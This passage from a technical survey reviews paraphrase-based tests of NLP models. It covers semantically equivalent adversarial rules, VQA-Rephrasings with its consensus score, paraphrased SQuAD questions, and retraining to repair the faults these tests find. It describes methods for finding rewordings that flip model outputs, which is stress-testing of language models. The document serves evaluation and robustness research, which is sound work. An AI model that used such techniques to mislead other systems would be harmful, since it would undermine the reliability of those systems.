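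Researchers used these generators for testing, but less than the improvement in quality might suggest. Huang and Chang used their own generator to add training examples, but the older SCPN to generate the attack. With five SCPN paraphrases per example, they reported that the attack broke 46.7% of SST examples. Retraining reduced this to 39.6% but also lowered accuracy by three points. Sun and colleagues used their own generator to build two adversarial test sets, which crowd workers validated and labelled.

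*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gave SCPN its most thorough check as a testing tool, running it as one of 14 attacks on BERT and a closely related model. Its success rate on SST sentences that the models had labelled correctly was 65.4% before the rewrites were filtered and 6.9% afterwards. A rewrite was kept only if all three classifiers in the study mislabelled it and at least four of five people gave it the original label. The drop in the success rate therefore overstates how many rewrites were invalid. Across the attacks, some 60–80% of the examples were removed because the other classifiers labelled them correctly or because too many words had changed. People disagreed about the label of 30–40% of the remaining examples and agreed on a different label from the original for another 20–30%.

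## Rewrite rules that expose repeated errors, 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues called a paraphrase that changes a model's output a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA). They derived search-and-replace rules, such as "color → colour", from many SEAs and called the rules semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). Each rule that people approve points to an error the model makes repeatedly. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models whose internals the tester can't inspect.

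### Scoring a paraphrase

To generate and score paraphrases, they used a form of back-translation from Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata's *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (2017). Ordinary back-translation passes a sentence through a single foreign sentence and loses anything that sentence doesn't express. Mallinson and colleagues translate into several foreign sentences, in more than one language if necessary, and translate them all back together. For each English word, the program averages the probabilities it gets from the different foreign sentences. This gives a probability P(x′ | x) for any paraphrase x′ of a sentence x. At best, these probabilities correlated only moderately with people's ratings of phrase pairs, at 0.53 compared with 0.41 for an older phrase-based score.

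P(x′ | x) can't serve as a similarity score by itself, because all the possible paraphrases of a sentence share a total probability of 1. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets a small share. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example in their conference talk. "Good movie" comes back unchanged with probability 0.35 and as "great movie" with probability 0.10. The single word "good" comes back unchanged with probability 0.70 and as "great" with probability 0.20. Both changes replace "good" with "great", but a cut-off of 0.15 on the raw probabilities would accept "great" and reject "great movie". Dividing each probability by the probability that the original comes back unchanged gives both a score of 0.29. "Good film", which has a raw probability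 of 0.34 as a paraphrase of "good movie", scores 0.97.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score is at least τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.0008, the value that best separated the paraphrases crowd workers accepted from those they rejected. A paraphrase can therefore pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence. The threshold is this low partly because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a couple of unlikely words shrink it quickly.

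To find a SEA, the program tries paraphrases in order of score until the output changes or the score falls below τ. Four rewrites of "What color is the tray?" changed the answer from pink to green. From highest to lowest score, they were "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" Ribeiro and colleagues considered the third close enough in meaning to be useful, but not the fourth, which is ungrammatical.

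### Turning single failures into rules

The program then looks for changes that work on many inputs:

1. It generates paraphrases of every input that the model gets right, and keeps those that change the output.
2. For each of these, it finds the shortest run of words that accounts for the change. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the candidate rule is "What → Which".
3. It adds more specific candidates that include a neighbouring word, such as "What color → Which color". It also replaces words with part-of-speech tags, which gives general candidates such as "What NOUN → Which NOUN".
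4. It applies each candidate wherever it fits, and drops it if fewer than 90% of the results count as equivalent. "What → Which" fails here because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
5. It selects a small set of the remaining rules for a person to judge.

The last step needs some care, since the rules that cause the most failures may all cause the same ones. Let R be the selected set, r(x) the result of applying rule r to input x, and B the number of rules a person is willing to read. SEA(x, r(x)) equals 1 if the rewrite is equivalent and changes the output, and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the set R, with at most B rules, that maximises

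Σₓ max_{r ∈ R} S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

Each input counts only once, at the score of the best rewrite that breaks it. A rule therefore adds nothing if the rules already selected break the same inputs with equally good rewrites.

Suppose there are three candidate rules and a person will read two. The table gives invented values of S · SEA for four questions:

| Question | What NOUN → Which NOUN | What color → Which color | color → colour |
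|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the bus? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| What color is the door? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| What kind of dog is it? | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Why is the color faded? | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **1.6** | **1.0** | **1.5** |

The program first picks "What NOUN → Which NOUN", which has the highest total. "What color → Which color" would now add nothing. "Color → colour" would add 0.3 on the bus question, where it raises the best score from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.7 on the last question. The program picks it second, bringing the total to 2.6. No other pair of rules has a higher total.

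This procedure is called greedy because it always takes the rule with the largest immediate gain. It is fast but can miss the best set. Finding the best set for certain is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly when there are many candidates. Suppose one rule breaks questions 2, 3, 4 and 5, another breaks 1, 2 and 3, and a third breaks 4, 5 and 6, all with a score of 1. The program takes the first rule because it breaks the most questions. Adding either of the others brings the total to five, although those two together break all six.

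The shortfall is limited because adding a rule never lowers the total, and a rule never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. For any non-negative objective with these two properties, each greedy choice closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After B choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B, and so at most 1/e, of that total. The tutorial *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* (2015) shows that greedy selection therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. This guarantee covers only the total score and can't correct a score that accepts bad paraphrases.

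### Rules found in three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a SQuAD reading comprehension model, a visual question-answering model, and a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Each flip rate below is the share of correct predictions that became wrong when they applied a rewrite rule.

| Task | Rule | Example of a rewrite and the change in output | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine??": 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
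| Reading comprehension | What VERB → So what VERB | "So what is a new trend in teaching?": co-teaching → educational institutions | 2% |
| Reading comprehension | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879?": nervous breakdown → relations | 1% |
| Visual questions | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which kind of floor is it?": wood → marble | 3.9% |
| Visual questions | Who is → Who's, and similar | "Who's holding the baby?": woman → man | 3.3% |
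| Visual questions | color → colour | "What colour is the jet?": gray → blue | 2.2% |
| Visual questions | Where is → Where's, and similar | "Where's the jet?": sky → airport | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | is → was | "It was a really good show to watch": positive → negative | 4% |
| Sentiment | movie → film | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked": negative → positive | 2% |
| Sentiment | film → movie | "Excellent movie": positive → negative | 1% |

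The answer to the Rhine question is the population of Cologne, which appears in the same passage. No single rate is large, but the four rules for visual question answering together flipped more than 10% of predictions.

Some of the failures have a simple explanation. The visual-question model and its data came from *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015), which treats "which" questions as a separate task where the answer is a region of the picture. The model that chose among written answers had therefore never seen a question beginning with "which" in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that it failed on "colour" because American spelling dominated the data. Ordinary test questions won't reveal such gaps in the training data if they have the same gaps.

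A rule's flip rate depends on how often the rule applies as well as how often it succeeds when applied. Allen Nie (2019) reports this objection from a reading group that discussed the paper. If only 2.2% of the questions contained the word "color", a flip rate of 2.2% would mean that the rule succeeded every time it applied. Doubling the question mark applies to almost every question, so its 3% flip rate is close to its success rate. The table's rates show how much damage each rule does on this data, but a tester measuring how badly a model handles British spelling needs the success rate among questions where the spelling changes.

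The sentiment rules are more surprising, since "movie" and "film" are both common in reviews. The classifier relied on single words and pairs of adjacent words, and the direction of the flips suggests it had learned to treat "film" as slightly favourable and "movie" as slightly unfavourable.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found broader evidence of such associations. They took the idea of replacement rules from Ribeiro and colleagues but looked for rules that would fool many models instead of one. They chose six of 63 classifiers and measured how much each synonym substitution pushed the six away from the correct label. They then applied the most damaging substitutions to new texts, changing up to 30% of the words, without querying the model under attack. On film reviews from the same collection that Ribeiro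 and colleagues used for training, the attack succeeded 87.7% of the time across the 63 models. Rules based only on how often each word appeared with each label in the training data still succeeded 79.0% of the time. Much of the weakness therefore came from the data, and any model trained on that data is likely to acquire it.

BERT was fooled less often, at rates of 58.3% on film reviews and 33.0% on news topics, compared with an average of 69.0% across all the models. These rates probably overstate oversensitivity, because some of the substitutions change the meaning, such as "average → mediocre" and "brilliant → brainy". Another produces "Chairman Bush" in a news story.

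### People against the program

Ribeiro and colleagues ran two experiments, both on visual questions and sentiment, to test whether people could do as well without the program. The first compared single paraphrases. For each task, they took 100 examples that the model got right and showed each one to three crowd workers, who had ten attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the model's prediction. They compared these paraphrases with the program's highest-scoring SEA for each example. In another condition, workers chose the closest in meaning from the program's five best. Other workers then rated how similar each paraphrase was to the original, from 1 to 5, and a paraphrase counted as equivalent if its median rating was at least 4.

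| Equivalent adversaries found in 300 trials | Visual questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People writing their own | 101 (34%) | 76 (25%) |
| Program's highest-scoring SEA | 108 (36%) | 78 (26%) |
| People choosing from the program's best five | 135 (45%) | 99 (33%) |

People who wrote their own paraphrases were about as successful as the program, but people did better when they chose from the program's suggestions. The program's top choice was sometimes not equivalent to the original, but the next four often included a good paraphrase, which people recognised easily.

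The program and the workers also found different failures, and in about a third of the trials only one of them succeeded. The program made small changes that workers had missed, such as replacing "Where are the men?" with "Where are the males?" On sentiment, its paraphrases differed from the originals by an average of 9 characters, and the workers' by 43. Workers also used the picture, which the program ignored. One expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?"

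In the second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked each of 26 participants to submit up to ten rules that preserved meaning and caused as many mistakes as possible. The participants were students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or NLP. They could browse examples, try out rules and see at once how many predictions each rule flipped. Each participant then judged 20 SEARs per task, and only the first ten they accepted counted.

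| Average per participant | Visual questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct predictions flipped by accepted SEARs | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct predictions flipped by both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| SEARs accepted out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |

The accepted SEARs flipped nearly five times as many predictions as the participants' own rules on visual questions, and over three times as many on sentiment. People writing rules have to preserve the meaning and also guess where the model is weak. Only half of the participants tried part-of-speech tags on visual questions, and 36% did on sentiment.

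The comparison was uneven because the program had already tried paraphrases of the whole validation set, while participants had about 15 minutes per task. The results show that the program saves experts a lot of work, but not that experts with more time would do as badly. Nie also remarks that the experts should, strictly speaking, have been linguistics students. That would matter more if the study had aimed to measure how well people can paraphrase, but the method is meant for people who build and debug models.

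### Where the scorer fails

The acceptance figures are the weakest part of the results. Participants rejected more than half of the visual-question rules, even though every rule had passed the 90% filter. One rejected rule, "on → in", turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" Another deleted "on" after a verb, so "What are the planes parked on?" became "What are the planes parked?" and the answer changed from "concrete" to "landing strip". Ribeiro and colleagues say that the scorer favours common words and doesn't penalise preposition changes enough.

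The filter can't catch these errors because it relies on the same score. The selection step may even make them more prominent, because a rule that changes a question's meaning will often change a good model's answer and so seem unusually good at exposing model errors. The method therefore needs human approval, and the 14.2% and 10.9% in the table include only rules that participants had approved.

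Participants approved rules more readily for sentiment, accepting 87% of them. Fewer of those rules used part-of-speech tags, so their effects were easier to see. The standard of equivalence may also have been easier to meet. For example, "The dialog is atrocious" and "It is atrocious" differ slightly in meaning, but both are negative.

Even a perfect scorer would have missed some kinds of failure. Paraphrases made by translation tend to keep the original sentence structure, which SCPN was designed to change. People sometimes rebuilt a sentence completely, for example by turning "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" The paraphrase models were also inaccurate on long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues restricted the method to sentences. It can't add or remove whole sentences, a kind of rewrite that Nie notes is important in attacks on question answering. Two years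 later, Ribeiro gave people's own ideas for tests a larger role in CheckList, a method for testing a model's behaviour.

### Retraining on the rules

A rule also makes repairs easy, because a program can apply it to the whole training set. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the rules that at least 20 of the 26 participants had accepted, four for visual questions and sixteen for sentiment. They added the rewritten examples to the training data and retrained both models. They then applied the same rules to validation examples that each model had answered correctly, so a model without these faults would make no errors.

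The error rate on these rewrites fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for visual questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment. On the original validation examples, the error rate rose from 44.4% to 45.7% for visual questions and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% for sentiment. Both changes were small enough to come from randomness in training.

The repair worked for these rules, but the test can't show whether the models became less sensitive to wording in general. A model that has learned to treat "colour" like "color" may still fail on "grey", and one that has learned to accept "Which kind" may fail on "Tell me what kind". The reading comprehension model that Jia and Liang retrained had the same problem.

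Training on one kind of change can even make a model worse at another. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) reports that training on one set of rule-generated textual entailment examples lowered a model's performance on a second set. Testing the SEAR repairs on approved rules held out of training would have been more informative, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not report such a test.

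In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) used the score S to pick paraphrases for training a stronger visual-question model, but didn't turn them into rules. The paraphrases changed 36.7% of the original model's answers, including some from wrong to right, and lowered its accuracy from 63.3% to 54.0%. A search for failures didn't inflate these figures, because the researchers chose each paraphrase for its similarity score and not for whether it fooled the model. After training on such paraphrases and on slightly altered picture data, the model changed 18.8% of its answers, and its accuracy on the paraphrases was 63.2%.

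Training and test paraphrases still came from the same generator, but they covered many more kinds of change than four rules do. Some were also invalid. Tang and colleagues showed people 100 questions with their top-scoring paraphrases, and the people rated 84% as similar in meaning. Even if the other 16% all changed the model's answer, they would account for less than half of the changes before retraining, but they could account for most of those that remained afterwards.

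## Reworded questions in reading comprehension and visual question answering, 2019

Most of the 2018 tests searched for wordings that made a model fail, so their results don't show how often an ordinary change of wording leads to a worse answer. Two datasets from 2019 avoid this problem because their rewordings were chosen independently of the models tested. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, collected human rephrasings of questions about pictures. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, generated paraphrases of SQuAD questions and had people filter them. Researchers can test later models on the same questions and compare the scores.

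### Three human rephrasings per question

Shah and colleagues called their dataset VQA-Rephrasings. They started from the validation part of VQA v2.0, a standard collection of questions about photographs, and drew one question at random for each of its 40,504 pictures. Crowd workers then produced the rephrasings in two stages:

1. Workers saw a question and its correct answer, but not the picture, and wrote three rephrasings that should have the same answer.
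2. Workers compared each rephrasing with the original, and marked it invalid if it would have a different answer or was ungrammatical.

The first stage produced 121,512 rephrasings. Workers marked 1,320 of them invalid, about 1%, and these went back to the first stage for rewriting. With the originals, the dataset has 162,016 questions.

Under the instructions, workers could not submit very minor tweaks or use the same strategy for all three rephrasings. They also saw examples of invalid rephrasings, with reasons. For example, "What color are the utensils?" is an invalid rephrasing of "What color are the plastic utensils?" because it drops "plastic". Shah and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on 50 questions and got the best rephrasings when they showed only invalid examples.

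Some of the published examples are doubtful, although the low rejection rate suggests clean data. One worker rephrased "Is this a low calorie meal?" as "Is this meal healthy?", which is not a fair test because a bowl of nuts is arguably healthy but not low in calories. "How high is the plane in the sky?" became "Do you know the plane's current altitude?" The literal answer is "no", but a person would take the question as a request for the altitude, so it is arguably a fair test of a model. Unlike Jia and Liang, who had tested people on their distracting sentences, Shah and colleagues did not measure how well people answer the rephrasings, so it is hard to say how much of a model's drop in performance comes from unfair pairs.

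### The consensus score

VQA v2.0 has ten human answers to each question. If n of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, the model's accuracy on that question is min(n/3, 1), according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). An answer that three or more people gave therefore scores 1, and an answer that one person gave scores 1/3.

Shah and colleagues wanted a stricter measure that gives credit only when a model answers several wordings correctly. Their consensus score, CS(k), takes a group of questions with the same meaning, looks at every subset of k questions, and reports the share of subsets in which the model gets every question right. Here "right" means any accuracy above zero, so agreeing with one person out of ten is enough. If the model gets m of the n questions in a group right, then

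CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and is zero if k is larger than m.

Suppose a group has four questions, A, B, C and D, and the model gets only D wrong. Three of the four questions are right, so CS(1) is 3/4. Three of the six pairs (AB, AC and BC) leave out D, so CS(2) is 3/6, or 1/2. Only one of the four triples, ABC, leaves out D, so CS(3) is 1/4. The single set of four includes D, so CS(4) is 0.

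| Right answers in a group of four | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score for the whole dataset is the average over all groups. CS(1) is then the share of all questions that the model gets right, and CS(4) is the share of groups in which it gets all four right.

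The consensus score measures both accuracy and consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings passes an invariance test but has a consensus score of zero. A low CS(4) can therefore come from a weak model or an inconsistent one, so it is most informative when compared with CS(1). A model that gets 60% of all questions right could have a CS(4) anywhere from 0, if every group contains at least one error, to 60%, if its errors fill whole groups.

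The score is also more lenient than an invariance test in that a model can switch between "couch" and "sofa" without losing points if some of the ten people gave one answer and others gave the other.

### Four models on the rephrasings

Shah and colleagues tested four published models that they had not trained on any of the rephrasings:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rephrasings | CS(1) | CS(4) |
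|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 59.08% | 46.87% | 56.68% | 32.76% |
| BUTD | 61.51% | 51.22% | 60.55% | 34.47% |
| Pythia | 64.08% | 54.20% | 63.43% | 39.49% |
| BAN | 64.97% | 55.87% | 64.88% | 39.87% |

All four models lost at least nine points of accuracy on the rephrasings. A group of Pythia models had won the 2018 VQA challenge, but the version tested here got all four wordings right for only 39.49% of the pictures. MUTAN lost the most, 12.2 points, even though it was the only model with an encoder made for whole sentences, which might be expected to help with rephrasing.

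The consensus scores need some caution. If the four wordings of a question are put in random order, the chance that a model gets the first two right and the last two wrong is CS(2) − 2 · CS(3) + CS(4), which can't be negative. For Pythia, whose CS(2) is 52.03% and CS(3) 45.94%, it comes to −0.36 points, and for BAN −1.95. Either the published figures contain an error or some groups don't have exactly four questions. The gap between CS(1) and CS(4) is over 20 points for every model and is probably real, but small differences between models are unreliable.

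Jolly and Kapoor, in *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?*, retrained BUTD with small changes and found a similar drop in accuracy, from 63.13% to 54.27%. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points on yes/no questions, 8.5 on questions with numerical answers and 11.5 on the rest. A model that misunderstands a yes/no question still has a good chance of guessing right, so the smaller drop on those questions doesn't necessarily mean better understanding.

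Jolly and Kapoor attribute part of the drop to style. The original questions resemble the ones the models trained on, whereas the rephrasings come from people who were told to find a different way of asking. The rephrasings are also longer: questions in VQA-Rephrasings average 7.15 words, compared with 6.32 in VQA v2.0. The drop therefore reflects both sensitivity to wording and unfamiliarity with this style. Anyone using it to predict a product's performance has to judge which style real users' questions will resemble.

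Models with nearly equal accuracy can have very different consensus scores. In *Contrast and Classify* (2020), a model with a BERT question encoder scored 66.46% on the VQA v2.0 validation questions, compared with 66.04% for BAN. The BERT-based model's CS(4) was 51.82%, about 12 points higher than BAN's.

### Paraphrases built around a suggestion

Gan and Ng trained a network to paraphrase a question, given a suggested word or phrase that the paraphrase should contain. Different suggestions lead to different paraphrases of the same question. They trained it on about 350,000 question pairs from WikiAnswers, the noisy collection that Fader and colleagues had used, and about 280,000 examples from the Quora data. In each pair, the suggestion was a phrase from the second question that was missing from the first. For example, the network might receive "what nutrients do green peppers have in them?"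 with the suggestion "contain", and learn to write "what nutrients does a green pepper contain?"

They then paraphrased SQuAD questions as follows:

1. A program looks up the question's words and phrases, up to six words long, in the paraphrase database PPDB. It keeps the entries with an equivalence score above 0.25 as suggestions.
2. The network writes a paraphrase for each suggestion.
3. A similarity model from Wieting and Gimpel compares each paraphrase with the original, and the program keeps only those that score above 0.95.
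4. Two crowd workers rate how far they agree that the paraphrase has the same meaning and that it is fluent, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

In one question, the European Court of Justice cannot uphold measures "incompatible with" something, which the answer has to name. The network produced a good paraphrase with "inconsistent with", but also one in which the court "has not been able to uphold" such measures, which changes the meaning from what the court may not do to what it has failed to do.

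Workers rated 3,000 of the paraphrases that had passed the strict automatic filter, and judged 78.1% equivalent in meaning and 78.6% fluent. Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if both workers agreed it had the same meaning, and picked one at random when several paraphrases of the same question passed. This left 1,062 questions, some of which may read awkwardly because Gan and Ng did not require fluency.

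The table gives the F1 scores and the number of answers that exactly match a correct answer, which is calculated from the percentages that Gan and Ng report.

| Model | F1, original | F1, paraphrased | Exact answers, original | Exact answers, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 888 | 848 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 715 | 693 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 720 | 678 |

BERT's drop of 3.15 points was between those of DrQA and BiDAF, two older reading comprehension models. In one failure, a model correctly answered "flattened" when asked what was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe, but answered "growth" when asked what was "going on with" them.

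These are net losses, and Gan and Ng did not report how many answers changed in each direction. DrQA, for instance, lost 22 more exact answers than it gained. That imbalance would be very unlikely to arise by chance if only 40 answers changed between right and wrong, but it would be within normal chance variation if more than about 126 did.

### Borrowing words from near a wrong answer

Gan and Ng also wrote 56 harder paraphrases by hand. They looked for SQuAD passages that contained a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, and reworded the question using words found near the wrong answer. According to one passage, instalments of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963", and the series was filmed for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. The model answers 2009 when asked in what year *Doctor Who* began being shown in HDTV, but 1963 when given the paraphrase "Since what year has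 Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

The rewording misleads a model that selects the part of the passage sharing the most words with the question and returns something of the right type from it. The new question shares "since" and "televised" with the sentence about 1963, and a year is the right type of answer. A reader who pays attention to "HDTV" won't be misled. Jia and Liang had exploited the same weakness by adding a sentence that resembled the question. Gan and Ng changed the question to resemble a sentence already in the passage, so the passage stays natural.

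| Model | F1, original | F1, borrowed words | Exact answers of 56, original | Exact answers of 56, borrowed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 46 | 32 |
| DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 40 | 22 |
| BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 42 | 17 |

The set has 56 questions, so each answer is worth 1.8 percentage points. That is enough to show that the borrowed words do harm. BERT lost a net 14 answers. Chance would explain this most easily if BERT had gained all 10 answers it originally got wrong and lost 24 others, but an imbalance that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The set is too small to measure the effect precisely. The margin of error on BERT's 57% exact answers is about 13 points either way, and DrQA and BiDAF are only five questions apart.

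Gan and Ng selected passages that suited the trick, so the 26-point drop in F1 doesn't show how often users will run into the problem by accident. This selection matters more than the number of questions. They also report no outside check of these 56 paraphrases, though they report one for the generated ones.

### Retraining on generated paraphrases

To make the models less sensitive to rewording, Gan and Ng used the same network to paraphrase SQuAD's training questions and added 25,000 of the paraphrases to the training data. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.9 for more variety, and nobody checked the paraphrases. On the 1,062 test paraphrases, F1 rose from 87.63 to 88.62 for BERT, from 74.25 to 75.00 for DrQA and from 73.51 to 75.94 for BiDAF. BiDAF recovered nearly three quarters of what it had lost, and the other two about a third. On SQuAD's ordinary development questions, each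 model lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

As with SCPN, the gains may not extend beyond the generator's own kinds of paraphrase. The experiment on borrowed words is less open to this objection because people wrote the test questions. To produce the training paraphrases, a program took phrases from sentences that contained a wrong answer of the right type and gave them to the network as suggestions. After retraining on 25,000 of these paraphrases, F1 on the 56 questions rose from 63.18 to 73.85 for BERT, from 48.94 to 49.86 for DrQA and from 38.30 to 47.49 for BiDAF. The models gave exact answers to seven, one and five more questions, respectively. F1 on ordinary questions fell by 0.5 to 1.3 points, a larger loss than in the earlier experiment.

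### How the two designs differ

| | VQA-Rephrasings | Paraphrased SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rewrites | Crowd workers | A network, with crowd workers as a filter |
| Original questions | 40,504 | 1,062 |
| Rewrites per question | 3 | 1 |
| Size of the changes | Minor tweaks not allowed | Close paraphrases only |
| Scoring | Average accuracy and all-or-nothing consensus | Average F1 and exact match |

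Scores fell 9 to 12 points on VQA-Rephrasings and 2 to 3 points on SQuAD, but the tests differed too much for this gap to show that visual question-answering models were more fragile. Shah and colleagues told their workers to avoid small changes, while Gan and Ng's 0.95 threshold removed most of the large ones. The scoring also differed. F1, used for SQuAD, gives credit for partly correct answers, while the VQA measure gives credit only for answers that match a person's, even if just one or two people gave them.

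People can restructure a question in ways that a database of phrases would not suggest, such as turning "Are the children related?" into "Do those children come from the same family?", but their paraphrases also drift further from the original meaning. Generated paraphrases are less varied, but it is practical to produce enough of them to use as training data.

One randomly chosen rewrite per question is enough to estimate the average drop in performance, because people usually ask a question-answering system a question only once. Finding out whether a model fails on the same questions however they are worded, or on different questions with each wording, takes several rewrites per question. This is why Shah and colleagues could report CS(4) and Gan and Ng could not. CS(4) can be lower than a user's chance of getting a right answer, but never higher.

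Recent vision-language models, which combine a language model with image input, can have similar average accuracy on original and reworded questions even when many individual answers change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, paraphrased multiple-choice questions about microscope slides for four systems. They detected no change in accuracy, but 8–23% of the answers changed. *OpenView* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on questions about what lies outside the picture went from 59.74% to 59.57% after another model reworded them, though these averages alone don't show how many answers changed.

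Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, had a language model write ten rephrasings of each question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave the same answer to every wording for 67% of the questions, and 85% of those answers were correct. It was therefore right on every wording for about 57% of the questions, which is in effect a consensus score for the original question and its ten rephrasings. Its ordinary accuracy was 78.7%. Some of the gap may come from bad rephrasings, since Rosenfeld and colleagues describe no human check of them.

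### Swapping a question's most important word

Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018), in *Are you tough enough?*, changed only one word per question, but chose the word that mattered most to the model. To find it, they used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. They then replaced that word in SQuAD questions in three ways. In "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?", "people" became:

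- "citizens", a synonym that human annotators had checked and corrected where necessary
- "those", the word with the most similar vector in GloVe, a set of word vectors that the tested models used as input
- a random word

They counted only questions that the model had originally answered correctly:

| Share of answers still correct | DrQA | BiDAF | QANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 64% | 65% | 70% |
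| Word with the nearest vector | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Random word | 43% | 48% | 51% |

Synonyms turned 30–36% of correct answers into wrong ones, far more than any single rule from Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2018. One reason is that LIME picks out the word the model depends on most, so these rates reflect a model's weak points more than its performance in ordinary use.

Rychalska and colleagues were more concerned that the models handled nearest-vector words better than true synonyms. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the nearest word is often an antonym, as with "up" and "down". They found that 37% of the nearest-vector swaps seriously changed the question's meaning, but DrQA kept its answer after 63% of those swaps. This points to overstability, although a passage may contain only one sensible answer even to a damaged question. The gap between synonyms and nearest-vector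 words is weaker evidence than the overstability, because it is only 2 to 5 points and each figure is based on at most 500 questions.

They also retrained DrQA with three extra copies of each question, each missing one random word, so that it would depend less on any single word. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 70% on synonyms, but it rose more on nearest-vector words, from 69% to 77%. After a swap that seriously changed the meaning, the retrained model changed its answer only 30% of the time, down from 37%. The retraining made the model less oversensitive but more overstable, as did the synonym training that Chen and colleagues later tried.

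### Implied questions are not rewordings

Shah and colleagues told their workers not to turn the question about the colour of the plastic utensils into "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" The answer changes from "white" to "yes", so the second question is not a rewording of the first. But anyone who answers "white" to the first should answer "yes" to the second. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) tested this kind of logical consistency. One model correctly answered "1" when asked how many birds were in a picture, but then said that there was not 1 bird, that there were 2, and that there were none.

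Ribeiro and colleagues write an implication as (q, a) → (q′, a′), meaning that if a is the correct answer to question q, then a′ must be the correct answer to question q′. This is not an invariance test, because a and a′ usually differ. A model could answer "1" to every wording of "How many birds are there?" and still answer "no" when asked whether there are any. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe tests with rephrasings, including Shah and colleagues' dataset, as orthogonal to their own. Ray, Sikka and colleagues built another dataset for the same purpose, ConVQA, in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*.

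Ribeiro and colleagues generated implied questions with grammatical rules. If the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", the rules produce three kinds of yes/no question:

- an equivalent question, "Is this a bathroom?" (yes)
- a necessary condition, "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" (yes)
- an incompatible alternative, "Is this a kitchen?" (no)

For SQuAD, where answers must come from the passage, the rules use the original answer to form a new question that asks for a detail in the original question. For example, "When did Zhenjin die?", with the answer 1285, becomes "Who died in 1285?"

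To check that the implications were valid, they showed workers a question and its answer without the picture or passage, then asked them the implied question. If the implication holds, workers can answer from the original question and answer alone. Workers answered 99% of the implied questions about pictures, and 97% of those answers were correct. They attempted only 13% of the control questions, which were ordinary questions about the same pictures.

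The models were much less reliable. After a correct answer, three visual question-answering models got 72.5–75.0% of the implied questions right, and four SQuAD models got 70.9–72.9%. The visual models did worst on incompatible alternatives, scoring 42–50%, where guessing would give 50%. When the correct count was n and the implied question asked whether there were n + 1, they scored 22–35%, and a model with a component built for counting scored lowest. Numbers appear in 12.3% of the dataset's answers but only 0.3% of its questions, so the models had learned to give numbers as answers but not to interpret them in questions.

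Adding implied questions to the training data raised the visual models' scores on new rule-generated questions to 94–95%. Their scores on implied questions written by people, which included negations and comparisons the rules did not cover, rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%.

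## Word-scrambled sentence pairs and the reliance on shared words, 2019 to 2021

A paraphrase detector that only counts shared words will accept "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as paraphrases, and an invariance test can't expose that fault.

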